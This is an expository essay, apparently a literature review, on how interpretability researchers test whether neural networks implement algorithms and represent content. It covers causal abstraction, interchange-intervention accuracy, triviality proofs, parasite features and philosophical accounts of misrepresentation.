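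| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | Random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both limits, as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms matched Alpaca about as well as Alpaca's accuracy allows. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. Both algorithms can do well without contradiction, since the first only leaves out one of the two comparisons that the second makes explicit.

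The other two algorithms did much worse, but still better than one might expect of wrong hypotheses. On a scale where a random rotation scores 0 and Alpaca's accuracy is 100, they scored 40 to 48. The limits affect the answer, so swapping information about them can sometimes produce the predicted output. An IIA is therefore easier to interpret next to the scores of rival algorithms than alone.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a rotation learned in one setting would work in another. They learned one for the limits 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, where the highest IIA was 0.94, and applied it unchanged to the limits 2.51 and 5.51, where the highest was 0.95. For the algorithm with two comparisons, the score fell only to 0.83, both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With the changed answers, the match failed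 mainly in the top layers at the last word, where the model prepares its answer. This suggests that the comparisons don't depend on the wording of the answer. An untrained network of the same design did not pass any of the transfer tests.

The results also indicate where Alpaca makes the comparisons. The match was best around the tenth layer, a word or two after the amount, and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model computes the comparisons at the first location and later copies them to the second. Each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the activation's dimensions.

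Alpaca is small and old by current standards, and the task has one narrow format. Still, we learn more from the experiment than we could from a probe, because swapping the comparisons usually changes Alpaca's answer as the algorithm predicts.

### From causal role to content

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to say what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. For them, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under a permitted re-description, such as a rotation. They then suggest that the matched parts of the network inherit the content of the algorithm's variables. In the hand-built network, the third and fourth neurons of the first hidden layer are matched to B₂, so together they would represent what B₂ stands for, which is whether the two faces have the same expression.

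The argument rests on a common view in philosophy, that an internal state has its meaning because of the role it plays in a larger system. Causal abstraction describes that whole role, both what produces the state and what the state produces. The two neurons have equal values exactly when the faces match, and the rest of the network treats the faces as matching if the values are equal, whatever faces the input contained. It is hard to name anything more the neurons would have to do to represent sameness.

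The account also covers Harding's three criteria. The neurons carry information about whether the faces match, and the network uses that information. The neurons can also misrepresent the faces, at least when an experimenter sets them to "different" for two smiling faces and the network answers incorrectly.

We learn less about this role from other methods. Erasing a property may show that a network uses it but, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark, not how. In the adding network, a probe might recover the third number from the activation that holds the sum of the first two. Geiger, Lu and colleagues argue that this activation still doesn't represent the third number in the causal sense, because the algorithm's intermediate sum doesn't depend on that number and the results of swapping the activation are consistent with this.

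However, a state can pass the test for a relation before the network has worked the relation out. For example, a hidden layer might only copy the shapes and faces, while later layers do all the comparing. If we match B₁ to the copies of the two shapes and swap both together, the answer will change exactly as the algorithm predicts. The IIA is then 1, even though the network hasn't yet compared the shapes at that layer.

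Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. A "not" reverses the direction, so not playing instruments implies not playing sitars. A simple algorithm for the task has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. DAS matched both variables at the ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00.

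The researchers then checked whether the part of the activation that matched "the first word implies the second" could be split further. They froze the first rotation and learned a second one inside that part, looking for dimensions that held the identity of one word alone. They found such dimensions, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They described the part as a "data structure" holding the two words, rather than a representation of the relation between them. When they ran the same check on the equality network, looking for the first object inside the part that matched B₁, the IIA was about 0.51. That network had computed whether the objects were the same without keeping the first object available for separate swaps.

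A perfect IIA for a relation is good evidence that the network uses the information in that part of its activation to determine the relation. To claim that the part represents the relation itself, researchers also need to show that it doesn't split into representations of the things related. The equality network and BERT both had perfect IIA, but only the equality network passed this second check.

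### Meaningful inputs and permitted re-descriptions

Neurons can inherit content from a network's inputs and outputs only if those inputs and outputs already have meanings. The hand-built network receives zeros and ones, and its third and fourth neurons respond to whether two of these inputs are equal. The neurons represent sameness of expression only if those two inputs stand for facial expressions. If the inputs instead encoded whether two arrows point up or down, the same neurons would represent sameness of direction.

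Geiger, Harding and Icard make this assumption openly and set aside the question of how inputs come to mean anything. The assumption matters for Alpaca too. If we read "3.50" as an amount, the swaps can show that the model compares an amount with a limit. But they can't show whether anything in the model is about money or only about the order of certain strings of digits.

The account also depends on which re-descriptions we permit. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate why this matters with a second circuit for the same task. One of its internal variables, D₁, records whether the shapes match, but nothing else in the circuit depends on it. The other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. The circuit has no variable for whether the faces match.

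Yet the second circuit implements the original algorithm if we translate D₁ and D₂ into B₁ and B₂. D₁ shows how the shapes are related, and D₂ shows whether the faces are related in the same way, so together they determine how the faces are related. Each pair of values for D₁ and D₂ therefore corresponds to exactly one pair for B₁ and B₂, and vice versa.

The interventions show how strained the translation is. We can set B₁ to "different" in the original algorithm by changing one value, but to do the same in the second circuit, we have to replace the rule for D₂ with a new one that ignores the shapes and outputs "yes" whenever the faces differ. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't follow the algorithm at all.

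Allowing only rotations excludes this translation, because whether D₁ and D₂ agree is not a weighted sum of the two. Most research on language models uses this kind of restriction, for much the same reason that researchers prefer linear probes. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that researchers could match only with a nonlinear re-description.

But they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that do need one. These networks add up a vector for each symbol. The vector's direction encodes which symbol it is, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to rotations would miss this code. However, Sutter and colleagues proved that if we remove all limits, nearly any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.

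Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even unrestricted re-descriptions as genuine implementations, because an experimenter can use them to control the network. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. We usually want an explanation to predict behaviour beyond the cases we have tested. If a child solves the task by comparing shapes, comparing faces and then comparing the two results, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state represented sameness only within some narrower range of things.

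For that kind of prediction, the re-description has to pick out states that the network sets correctly on new inputs. An arbitrary translation gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that linear re-descriptions can do it. The study used variables located in this way to predict how well language models would do on altered versions of a task. An altered version of the price task, for example, might give the amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they applied an algorithm they already used to the new input.

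## Can a network pass the causal-abstraction test without having the representation?

If DAS finds a high IIA, an experimenter can control the network's output in the way the algorithm predicts. But DAS trains the alignment map to produce this result, so the map may be doing some of the computation we attribute to the network. Critics have described several ways a network can pass the test like this, and almost any network can pass if the map is flexible enough.

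### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the alignment map, the test excludes nothing. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for it, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a numbered list (texts and digital images are countable)
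- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare
- the network gives the right answer on every input.

Language models that can do the task roughly meet these conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second condition for transformers. The third can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may have some words it can never rank first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

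The idea of the proof is easiest to see in the task of comparing two shapes and two faces. Each of the 16 possible inputs consists of four zeros and ones, which we can read as a binary number k from 0 to 15. If a network solves the task and has a two-neuron layer whose activation is different for each input, we can define an alignment map that re-describes the activation for input k as (k, k). We then match B₁, the variable for whether the shapes are the same, to the first number.

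In the earlier example, the base (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source (1, 0, 1, 1) have the numbers 14 and 11, so the map turns their activations into (14, 14) and (11, 11). Swapping B₁ gives (11, 14), a pair that no input produces. To finish the swap, we have to translate this pair back into an activation, and we can choose any activation that isn't already assigned to another pair. Since 11 identifies the source and 14 the base, the pair determines the algorithm's answer, which would be "yes". So we define the map to translate (11, 14) into an activation that makes the network answer "yes". There are 240 such mixed pairs and infinitely many activations for each answer, so every pair can have its own activation. The IIA for B₁ is then 1.

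This construction doesn't depend on how the network works, because the map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. If the algorithm had a variable for whether the first shape was a diamond, we would keep the numbering and change only the activations assigned to the mixed pairs.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, whose input can be recovered from its output. With rotations, the IIA for the shape and face comparisons fell in the network's third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With the flexible map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. So the fall appears only if we assume a linear code, though it had looked like evidence that the network finishes comparing before the third layer. Even on a network with random weights, the flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80 per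 cent.

They then studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. They tested it on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the experiment goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that can.

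The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. When the map was a rotation, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

Training doesn't always find a map, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists. For an algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, since the object's identity seems to be present in the layer.

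Probes have a similar problem, since a large MLP probe can do the computing that a researcher hopes to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear codes, but admit they can't justify this formally.

### Putnam, Searle and the value of prediction

Philosophers of mind have known of a similar problem for decades. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the states of a computational model and change in step with them. He later argued that this condition is too easy to satisfy. A rock passes through a long series of physical states, so we can label the first with the first state of any program, the second with the second, and so on. John Searle made the same point about the wall behind his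 desk, saying that some pattern of its moving molecules must have the structure of WordStar, an early word processor.

Geiger, Harding and Icard single out a reply by David Chalmers, who requires the system to have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation's parts. The labels on the rock describe only what happened, not what the rock would have done if one of its parts had been in a different state. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, because every swap tests what the network would do in a different state. The theorem shows that the requirement is still too weak if the labels can be arbitrarily complicated, since the lookup table gets every swap right.

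Geiger, Harding and Icard answer that a match explains a network only if it predicts what the network will do in cases we haven't tested. The labels on the rock fail because we have to wait for the rock's next state before we can label it. The lookup table fails too, because if we added a new shape to the task, someone would have to work out the algorithm's answers and enter them before the table could give the right result.

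The experiments offer some support for this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, the IIA was low. But the rotation that Wu and colleagues learned for Alpaca's price comparisons worked about as well with new price limits. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a central part, since their proof shows that a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

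### Directions that only seem to carry a variable

Rotations can't act as lookup tables, but patching a single direction can still give misleading results. Makelov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) described this as an "interpretability illusion". Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain it in terms of two directions, one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and another that can change the output but doesn't vary with the input.

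Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later neuron takes input from it. The second is 0 for every sentence, but raising it to 1 would switch the network's output from "is" to "are". Neither neuron passes information about grammatical number to the rest of the network, so that information must reach the output by another route.

We now swap along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two neurons. A singular base has the activation (−1, 0) and a plural source has (1, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), has a projection of about 1.41 on v, so the swap adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to the base and gives (0, 1). The second neuron is now 1, so the network outputs "are". A rotation can have v as one of its axes, so DAS could identify this direction as carrying grammatical number.

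Makelov and colleagues call such results unfaithful because they depend on the null space, the set of changes to an activation that have no effect on the network's later computation. Wu and colleagues, who ran the Alpaca experiment, replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in the null space. This happens in the network that computes "and". Its output depends only on whether h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, so raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount has no effect. The direction for the first input, (0.94, 0.34), changes the difference between the two neurons as well as their sum, so it lies partly in the null space.

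This reply seems correct but incomplete, because the two cases differ. In the "and" network, the sum that determines the answer is 1.28 higher when the first input is 1, whether or not anyone intervenes. In the illusion, the neuron that can change the answer has the same value for singular and plural subjects until the experimenter intervenes. A researcher can check for this difference by recording whether the part of the direction that affects the output varies with the property on ordinary inputs.

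### More than one algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, shows that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. Sometimes this is harmless, as when two of the algorithms that matched Alpaca differed only in how much detail they included. It is more troubling if the algorithms are incompatible accounts of what the network computes.

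This can happen in the example with shapes and faces. If the inputs are coded as zeros and ones, the answer is "yes" whenever an even number of them are 1. A different algorithm could therefore compare the first shape's code with the first face's code, compare the second shape's code with the second face's code, and then compare the two results. It would always give the right answer without checking whether the two shapes match.

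If a layer only copies the four inputs, the original algorithm has an IIA of 1 when we swap the two shapes together, and the rival algorithm also has an IIA of 1 when we swap the first shape and the first face.

We can tell the two algorithms apart in the first hidden layer of the hand-built network. Every neuron in that layer is 0 for two diamonds with two frowns and for two diamonds with two smiles. The rival algorithm's first comparison comes out "same" on one of these inputs and "different" on the other, so under the rival, swapping in the layer's activations from each input should have different effects. It can't, because the activations are identical. Testing every layer therefore removes some of the ambiguity, but only between algorithms that somebody has thought of.

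In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without specifying an algorithm. For each model, they make variants by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether the model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The pair's score ranges from 0, when each model is always closer to its own variant, to 1, when the other model is closer about half the time.

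To test the method, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each program. Pairs of transformers with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting program and one counting program.

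On indirect object identification, the average score between the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models was only 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different components for the task. The method can therefore show that two models share an interpretation, but not what that interpretation is. It also relies on researchers already knowing which components they can alter safely.

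### Activations that no input produces

A swap combines parts of two activations, and the network may never produce the combined activation by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) distinguishes harmless cases, where the unusual part of the activation has no effect on the output, from pernicious ones, where it triggers behaviour that the network wouldn't otherwise show.

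The two-neuron illusion involves both a harmless and a pernicious change. The network's ordinary activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the swap produces (0, 1). Changing the first neuron is harmless because nothing depends on it. The change to the second is pernicious because that neuron is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so the network's response to a 1 plays no part in its behaviour on those inputs.

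The triviality proof also relies on activations that no input produces. Sutter and colleagues assign every mixed pair to such an activation, so a researcher who compared patched activations with ordinary ones would notice the difference. Other swaps pass this check. In the hand-built network, swapping B₁ gave (1, 0, 1, 0), which is also the layer's activation for a square, a diamond, a smile and a frown.

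An unfamiliar activation is a reason to look for further evidence, but rejecting every one would be too strict, because swaps are meant to test what the network would do in circumstances that its inputs may never create. For example, two values of an algorithm's variables may never occur together on ordinary inputs.

### Parasite features

The most recent objection concerns swaps that can produce ordinary activations. A variable in an algorithm has an input side (whatever sets its value) and an output side (whatever its value changes). Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite feature as one that takes its input side from one direction in the network and its output side from another, although the network doesn't connect the two.

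They call the first a discriminative direction. Every input with a certain property projects onto it above some threshold d, and every input without the property projects below −d. The second is a steering direction. Any activation whose projection on it is above a threshold s leads to one output, and any activation whose projection is below −s leads to the other.

#### A neuron with no outgoing connections

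Suppose a language model matches verbs to subjects correctly, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and one of its layers has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A copy of the model has one extra neuron in that layer, and the neuron's value is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman. The extra neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves like the original on every input.

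Consider an absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb for a man and a plural verb for a woman, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The copy doesn't follow this rule, but an alignment map can make it look as if it had a variable for it. Any swap of one dimension under an invertible linear map has the form

h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w,

where r is the direction along which we measure the difference between source and base, and w is the direction along which we add it. The two must satisfy r · w = 1.

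Write each activation as two numbers, the gender neuron and the projection on the number direction, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), since both are singular. Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1.5). The two activations differ by 2 along r, so swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1.5) = (1, 2).

The second number is now well within the plural range, and the model continues with "are". A swap between two sentences about men changes nothing, because the gender neuron has the same value in both. The swaps suggest that gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

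This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, with two differences. The model uses the number direction all the time, whereas their second direction was inactive on normal inputs. The swap also combines two separate concepts, gender and number. The patched activation may therefore be an ordinary one, such as the model might produce for "the women".

#### When a linear map can do this

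Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever the two directions are not parallel and

g / e > (m + s) / 2d.

Here m is the largest absolute value of any ordinary activation's projection on the steering direction, and g is the smallest distance between such an absolute value and the threshold s. The quantity e is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same group. The condition ensures that a swap moves the activation far enough to change the output when the inputs come from different groups, but not when they come from the same group.

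Suppose the gender neuron is always within 0.05 of −1 or 1, so that e is 0.1 and d can be 0.9. Let the projection on the number direction be −1 for every sentence, and let s be 0.5, so that m is 1 and g is 0.5. Then g/e is 5 and (m + s)/(2d) is about 0.83, so the condition holds. If the two directions are at right angles, any multiple of the steering direction between 0.83 and 5 will work in w, including the 1.5 used in the example.

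Rotations can have parasite features too, but the conditions are stricter because r and w must be the same direction. In the example, a rotation using the direction halfway between the two would add (1, 1) and give (0, 0), which is on the border between singular and plural. A rotation can't amplify the difference, so the groups have to start further apart. If the gender neuron were −3 for men and 3 for women, the same swap would give (0, 2), and the verb would be plural.

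#### Gender and verbs in a real model

Real models have many directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, even though nobody has added neurons to mislead researchers. Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in such models using maps that rotate the whole activation and then stretch two of its dimensions. These maps are slightly more expressive than the rotations used in ordinary DAS. The researchers knew of no other study that had used them, though some studies have used the wider class of all invertible linear maps.

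They first tried to make the gender of a subject control the number of the verb in Pythia 1B, a model with a billion weights. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 other pairs. The new maps had strong effects across many layers, while rotations had weaker, less consistent effects.

In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer for each kind of map, the new map raised the odds of the intended verb about 17-fold and the rotation raised them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, the new map raised them about 12-fold and the rotation about 13-fold. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature there too, but a 13-fold effect on a rule that English doesn't have is a reason for concern.

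This case is easy to catch because these models don't use plural verbs for women on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would have proposed the rule. A parasite feature does more harm when it supports an algorithm that researchers find plausible.

#### Carrying the one

The usual method of adding two-digit numbers is such an algorithm. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1, then add the carried 1 to 2 and 6 to get 91. When we add 18 and 11, we carry nothing. If a network has a variable for the carry, then setting that variable to its value from 18 + 11 while the network adds 27 and 64 should change the output from 91 to 81.

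Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets 99.1 per cent of such sums right. A previous benchmark had listed the carry as a variable the model might use, but rotations failed to find it. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could change the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts. At layer 20, the swaps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model carries the one and that rotations had been too weak to show it.

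Several further tests contradict this conclusion. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane formed by the map's two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. In the same test on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

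They also ablated the plane by removing it from the activation and letting the model finish the sum. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed ten random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent. The loss is slightly larger than for random planes, but one would expect a much larger loss if the model relied on this plane to carry. The test isn't conclusive, because later layers can compensate for missing information, as the erasure experiments showed.

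The strongest evidence came from training the map to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Using the same distinction between sums with and without a carry, Sutter and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 because of a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries.

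None of this shows that Llama has no variable for the carry. The model may encode one nonlinearly, somewhere that these maps can't reach.

#### Parasites that generalise

Tests on new inputs exposed the flexible maps for Pythia, but another experiment suggests that they would not expose parasite features. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had it name the sentiment, which depends only on the adjectives. They trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the noun was about entertainment or food, then tested it with nouns and adjectives that had not occurred in training. A swap between the two kinds of noun still raised the probability of the intended sentiment, relative to the other one, by a factor of 37.

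The map passed because the model has both of the directions it uses. One distinguishes concerts from breakfasts, including ones the map wasn't trained on, and the other changes the sentiment, but the model doesn't connect the two. Prediction on new inputs is therefore a weaker defence than Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply to triviality may suggest, at least when all the predictions are about the results of swaps. The absurd algorithm fails if we also use it to predict what the model will do with ordinary sentences. The carry algorithm passes this kind of test as well, because it gives the right sums.

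The definition of a parasite feature also has a weakness, because it requires that the network doesn't connect the two directions, and Sutter and colleagues explain only informally what this means. They say the directions may concern unrelated concepts, or moving along one may have no effect on how the other works. This is easy to judge for gender and verb number. But any correct method of addition has to connect the carry and the tens digit somehow, so the judgement there rests on the ablation and the absurd variants.

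Nobody yet knows how common parasite features are. The theorem's conditions look easy to meet, and Sutter and colleagues found examples in each of the tasks they tried. They speculate that probes have the same weakness, since a direction a probe finds for one property may happen to steer an unrelated output. In a hiring model, a map could combine a direction that separates applicants by race with one that raises the score.

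### Which safeguards meet which objection

Researchers have several checks to choose from, and most of them address only some of these problems.

| Check | What it guards against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations | Lookup tables, as in the triviality proof | Illusory directions and some parasite features |
| Repeat the search on an untrained network | Maps that do the computing themselves | Parasite features built from directions that training created |
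| Test on new kinds of input | Maps that memorise their training data | Parasite features, as with concerts and breakfasts |
| Compare patched activations with ordinary ones | Behaviour that only the intervention triggers | Parasite features that lead to familiar activations |
| Ablate the dimensions found | Illusory directions and parasite features | Cases where later layers hide the damage |
| Test rival algorithms at every layer | Several algorithms with the same score | Rivals that nobody has proposed |

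Allowing only rotations rules out genuine nonlinear codes along with the lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues recommend more expressive maps for tasks where rotations fail, as long as researchers then check for parasites. The 2025 paper on triviality advises using only linear maps for networks where linear codes seem likely.

The untrained network is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing about the task. If the map reaches 100 per cent there, as it did with Pythia, a score of 100 per cent on the trained model is no evidence that the model has the representation. But a low score on the untrained network doesn't rule out parasites in the trained one, because training may create them. The direction that changes Llama's answer by 10, for example, presumably exists only because the model learned arithmetic.

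Ablation tests whether the network needs the dimensions, whereas a swap tests only whether an experimenter can use them, and for the carry the two gave opposite results. Another control is to test an absurd algorithm, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels. If an auditor finds that swapping a supposed race variable changes a hiring model's scores, they could train the same kind of map to make race control something it couldn't plausibly affect, such as the format of the output. If that works equally well, the first result is weak evidence that the model uses race to set the score.

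## Must a representation be able to be wrong, and about what?

Even if a state inside a network passes every check in the last section, so that it carries a variable and later layers use it, many philosophers would not call it a representation unless it could be wrong. A map can be wrong by showing a bridge that isn't there, and the explanation of the error over "waltzes" likewise assumed that a state in the model could mark the word wrongly. Testing only whether a state carries information can't show when the state is wrong.

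### Why a correlation is never mistaken

Suppose a neuron is active for 95 of 100 sentences with plural subjects and for 5 of 100 with singular ones. Knowing whether it is active removes about 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron with the reverse pattern, active for 5 of the plural sentences and 95 of the singular ones, would carry the same amount of information. Mutual information measures how reliably two things vary together, so it can't establish which activation is right for a plural subject, or whether the first neuron's ten exceptions are errors.

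Baker and colleagues make the same point with glasses that swap left and right in the wearer's view. The wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right. It's natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though it carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a stricter sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that carrying information, for Dretske, is factive: a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible by definition.

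Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) illustrate it in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with a brain state that dogs normally cause but a horse also causes in poor light. The state might simply represent "dog, or horse in poor light".

A probe's error rate measures how often its output differs from labels that a researcher supplied. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue for interpretability researchers, considers an image classifier that responds to a raccoon as it does to cats. We call this a mistake because we want the classifier to pick out cats. Philosophers have instead looked for a state that is wrong by the system's own standard.

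Landau and Keren apply the objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models increasingly represent a single underlying reality in the same way. The main evidence is that pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in another, and more so as models grow. Landau and Keren reply that this doesn't show what the activations represent, because two models that both confused cows at night with horses would also match each other well. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more common in larger models.

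### Correcting an error to show that it was one

Harding's corrective edit uses a task to define which answer is correct. To make the edit for "waltzes", a researcher would train several part-of-speech probes, of kinds that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read the activation. If one probe gives the correct answer, "noun", a probability of 0.1, the edit must bring the predictions of that probe and all the others closer to it. Harding measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is −log₂ of the probability given to "noun". Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the distance from 3.3 bits to 0.3. Probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", should give almost the same predictions as before.

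The output must then improve in a way that fits the explanation, because an edit might just push the model towards answering "grammatical". One check is to make the same edit on "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is the only verb. Moving "waltzes" towards "noun" should make the model less likely to answer "grammatical".

Harding argues that swapping in an activation from another input can't show how the model would behave if it had represented the current input correctly. A researcher who copies the activation for a noun from a sentence that the model handles well must already assume that this activation represents the noun correctly. The swap also puts the model in the state it had for that other sentence, which is different from correcting its representation of the current one.

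Harding's test can find real faults in a model, but only relative to a task the researcher has specified. If the task were to predict the judgements of hurried readers who stumble over "waltzes", the same activation might not need correcting.

### What training makes a state for

Function-based (teleosemantic) accounts are meant to provide a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the researcher. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to, because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Its thumping noise is a by-product. Ruth Millikan applies this idea to internal states. Dretske's related later view is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state whose function is to indicate horses still has that function when a cow sets it off, so it misrepresents the cow.

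These accounts began with evolution, but Landau and Keren point out that learning can also give a state its function in Nicholas Shea's version. Shea starts from something a system does reliably because selection or learning has stabilised it. A state represents a property if its correlation with that property helps explain how the system does this. The account suits neural networks because training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. In Othello-GPT, for example, training presumably preserved the internal record of the board because it helped the network predict legal moves. If the record shows a white disc as black, it is wrong whatever researchers wanted from it.

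On such accounts, what a state represents depends heavily on its history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary past, so the classical accounts imply that its brain states represent nothing. Shea accepts that these states have no settled content at first but thinks they would gain it as Swampman learned from its successes and failures.

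Random starting weights could likewise, by an enormous coincidence, be identical to those of a trained network. The two networks would respond identically to every probe, patch and swap. If a historical account is right, only the trained one would have states with functions, so no test on a finished network can establish by itself that the network represents anything. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that researchers must also study what training selected a state for.

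It's often unclear what function a language model's internal states have. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that learning from examples in a prompt may or may not count as the kind of learning that gives a state its function. A model trained only to predict text may be doing well when it continues a passage with "the earth is flat", so by that standard its internal states needn't have been wrong about anything. Harding cites a suggestion by Mollo and Millière that later tuning gives models tasks that involve the world, which could supply a different standard.

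A commenter on the forum dialogue rejects functions altogether, arguing that we can be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet even if the difference never mattered to our survival. The commenter proposes instead that a "horse" state is mistaken about a cow at night if it leads to false predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. If the observer expects either a horse or a cow, the state may simply mean "horse or cow at night". An advantage is that researchers can test this proposal on a finished network, provided the network makes predictions that can turn out false.

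### Accounts that ask for less

Some researchers require only that a representation hold usable information. Baker and colleagues describe this as one of three common conceptions. On this conception, a state is a representation if it holds information relevant to a system's goals in a format the system could read, even if nothing reads it. The object tokens in the last layers of the counting network would then represent the number of shapes, although patching them had no effect on the answer.

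Error is still possible, but only relative to assumptions about the goals or the reader. Suppose that faces and face-like electrical outlets produce different patterns of activity in a brain area, but no weighted sum of that activity separates the two groups perfectly. A linear reader will then classify some outlets as faces, while a more flexible one would not. If we assume that the rest of the brain reads the area linearly, we can call these cases misrepresentations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this conception can't settle a disagreement about which goals or readers to assume.

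Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires more than usability but does not require that a representation be able to misrepresent. In his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He rejects the idea, which he finds in both Shea and Harding, that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well on them.

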